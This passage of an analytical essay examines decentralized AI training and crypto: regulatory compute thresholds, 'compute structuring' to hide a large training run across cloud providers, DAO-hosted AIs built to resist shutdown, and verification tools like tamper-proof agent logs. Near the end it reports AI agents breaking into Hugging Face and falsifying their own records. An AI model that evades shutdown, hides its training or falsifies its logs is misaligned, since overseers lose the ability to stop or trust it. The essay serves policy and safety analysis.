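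The last point is true for many purposes. A clinic that wants to summarise its records privately doesn't need the best model. But Altman and Musk wanted many AIs so that the others could restrain a dangerous one, which would require the AIs to have roughly equal abilities. Many modest systems can free people from depending on OpenAI for everyday work without limiting what OpenAI, or a government that controlled it, could do with a much stronger model.

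Vance-Law and Bligen add that most of the alternatives fall outside the safety debate, which concerns a few frontier systems. That seems right for now, since most of these projects are too weak to threaten anyone. The conclusion also suits builders, who supplied many of the interviews and wrote the three case studies. Even a system that works may not be popular or affordable. Allen and colleagues complain that the industry has focused on showing that decentralized training is possible and has rarely compared its cost rigorously with that of centralized training.

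### What scattered training does to regulation

Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the computation at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk, and about a two-hundredth of California's threshold in SB 53. If decentralized runs kept growing twentyfold a year from March 2026, they would pass the EU's threshold in about a year and California's in less than two. They could become a problem for regulators long before they catch up with the leading companies.

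The law might then have nobody to regulate. SB 53's main duties depend on a developer's revenue, and a loose network of computer owners may have none. Officials could try to treat whoever wrote the training software as the developer, but that person might have no power to stop the training run.

An ordinary company could also use these methods to hide a large training run, which Kryś and colleagues call "compute structuring". Suppose a developer needs 10^26 operations and splits the work among 20 cloud providers. Each provider handles 5 × 10^24 operations, far too few to have triggered the customer checks in SB 1047. The providers might notice regular bursts of data between the sites, but only if they compared records. INTELLECT-1's sites trained for 38 minutes between exchanges, and a developer hiding a run could wait longer or vary the timing. Kryś and colleagues think compute structuring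 has become much easier, but don't know how likely anyone is to try it.

Rules about hardware would hold up better. Decentralized training needs at least as many chips as ordinary training, so export controls would still limit it. Buterin's soft pause might work too, since Covenant's contributors used the kind of industrial chips he wants to fit with an off switch. Pluralis's approach would be harder to control if it ever worked at large scale, because it can use consumer graphics cards, which Buterin would exempt.

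Instead of training a strong model from scratch, though, decentralized groups can download one and improve it, as Prime Intellect did with INTELLECT-2. Kryś and colleagues point out that this later stage of training suits scattered computers particularly well. A law that measured only the computation a group added could miss a dangerous model if a much larger developer had already done most of the work of building it.

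### An AI that nobody can turn off

Some crypto developers want a decentralized autonomous organisation (DAO) to run an AI. Members of a DAO vote with tokens, and software on a blockchain carries out their decisions, including payments. A DAO could pay 20 hosts in different countries to run copies of the same model. If each host independently had a 95 percent chance of obeying an order to shut its copy down, the chance that all 20 obeyed would be only 36 percent. The DAO could use its remaining money to replace the hosts that obeyed.

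This resilience would appeal to someone who relied on Fable 5 in June, since no single letter could cut off the service. Bitcoin has run for more than a decade without a major outage, which suggests such a system can last. But the same design would protect a misaligned AI from people trying to stop it. An AI with its own cryptocurrency might not even need the DAO's members to vote, because it could rent new computers by itself. Allen and colleagues list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining the two technologies, and say researchers must still work out which of these threats are realistic.

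According to Kryś and colleagues, no training network was fully decentralized as of mid-2025. They also noted that people in the field had recognised the lack of an off switch but had not found a clear solution. Today's networks are easier to stop than their supporters might like, because officials could approach Cloudflare, the owners of expensive chips, or the three people who held Bittensor's keys. The central control that Dare complained about would also let someone intervene in an emergency. If Bittensor's reformers remove it, they will need another way to stop a dangerous system, perhaps one that requires agreement among many independent people.

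### Proof instead of trust

Crypto's most useful contribution to AI safety may be its tools for checking what a computer has done. A customer who pays for a large model can't easily tell whether the host is running a smaller, cheaper one instead. A zero-knowledge proof or a secure chip can show that the host ran the right program on the right input. The same tools could let an inspector confirm some facts about a model without seeing a company's secrets, which might make regulation less intrusive. They can't show that the model's answer is true or its goals are good.

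Tricia Wang, who leads the Advanced AI Society, wants to use such tools to control AI agents. *The AI industry 'hates crypto people'* (Roberts, 2026) describes the group's standard for "proof of control", under which an agent has to prove that it has permission for each action and can't falsify its own log. Wang argues that people can't personally approve trillions of actions, and that the public shouldn't have to rely on AI companies or outside evaluators for assurance that everything is under control. Several of her colleagues come from the crypto industry and would benefit if the idea caught on. But the group's advisory board also includes Bruce Schneier, an early critic of the Clipper chip, and the Linux Foundation hosts the first version of the standard.

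A log that agents couldn't alter would have helped the people investigating July's attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents falsified some of their records. It probably wouldn't have prevented the attack, because the agents got in through flaws in the software, and a computer that requires proof of permission can still have such flaws.
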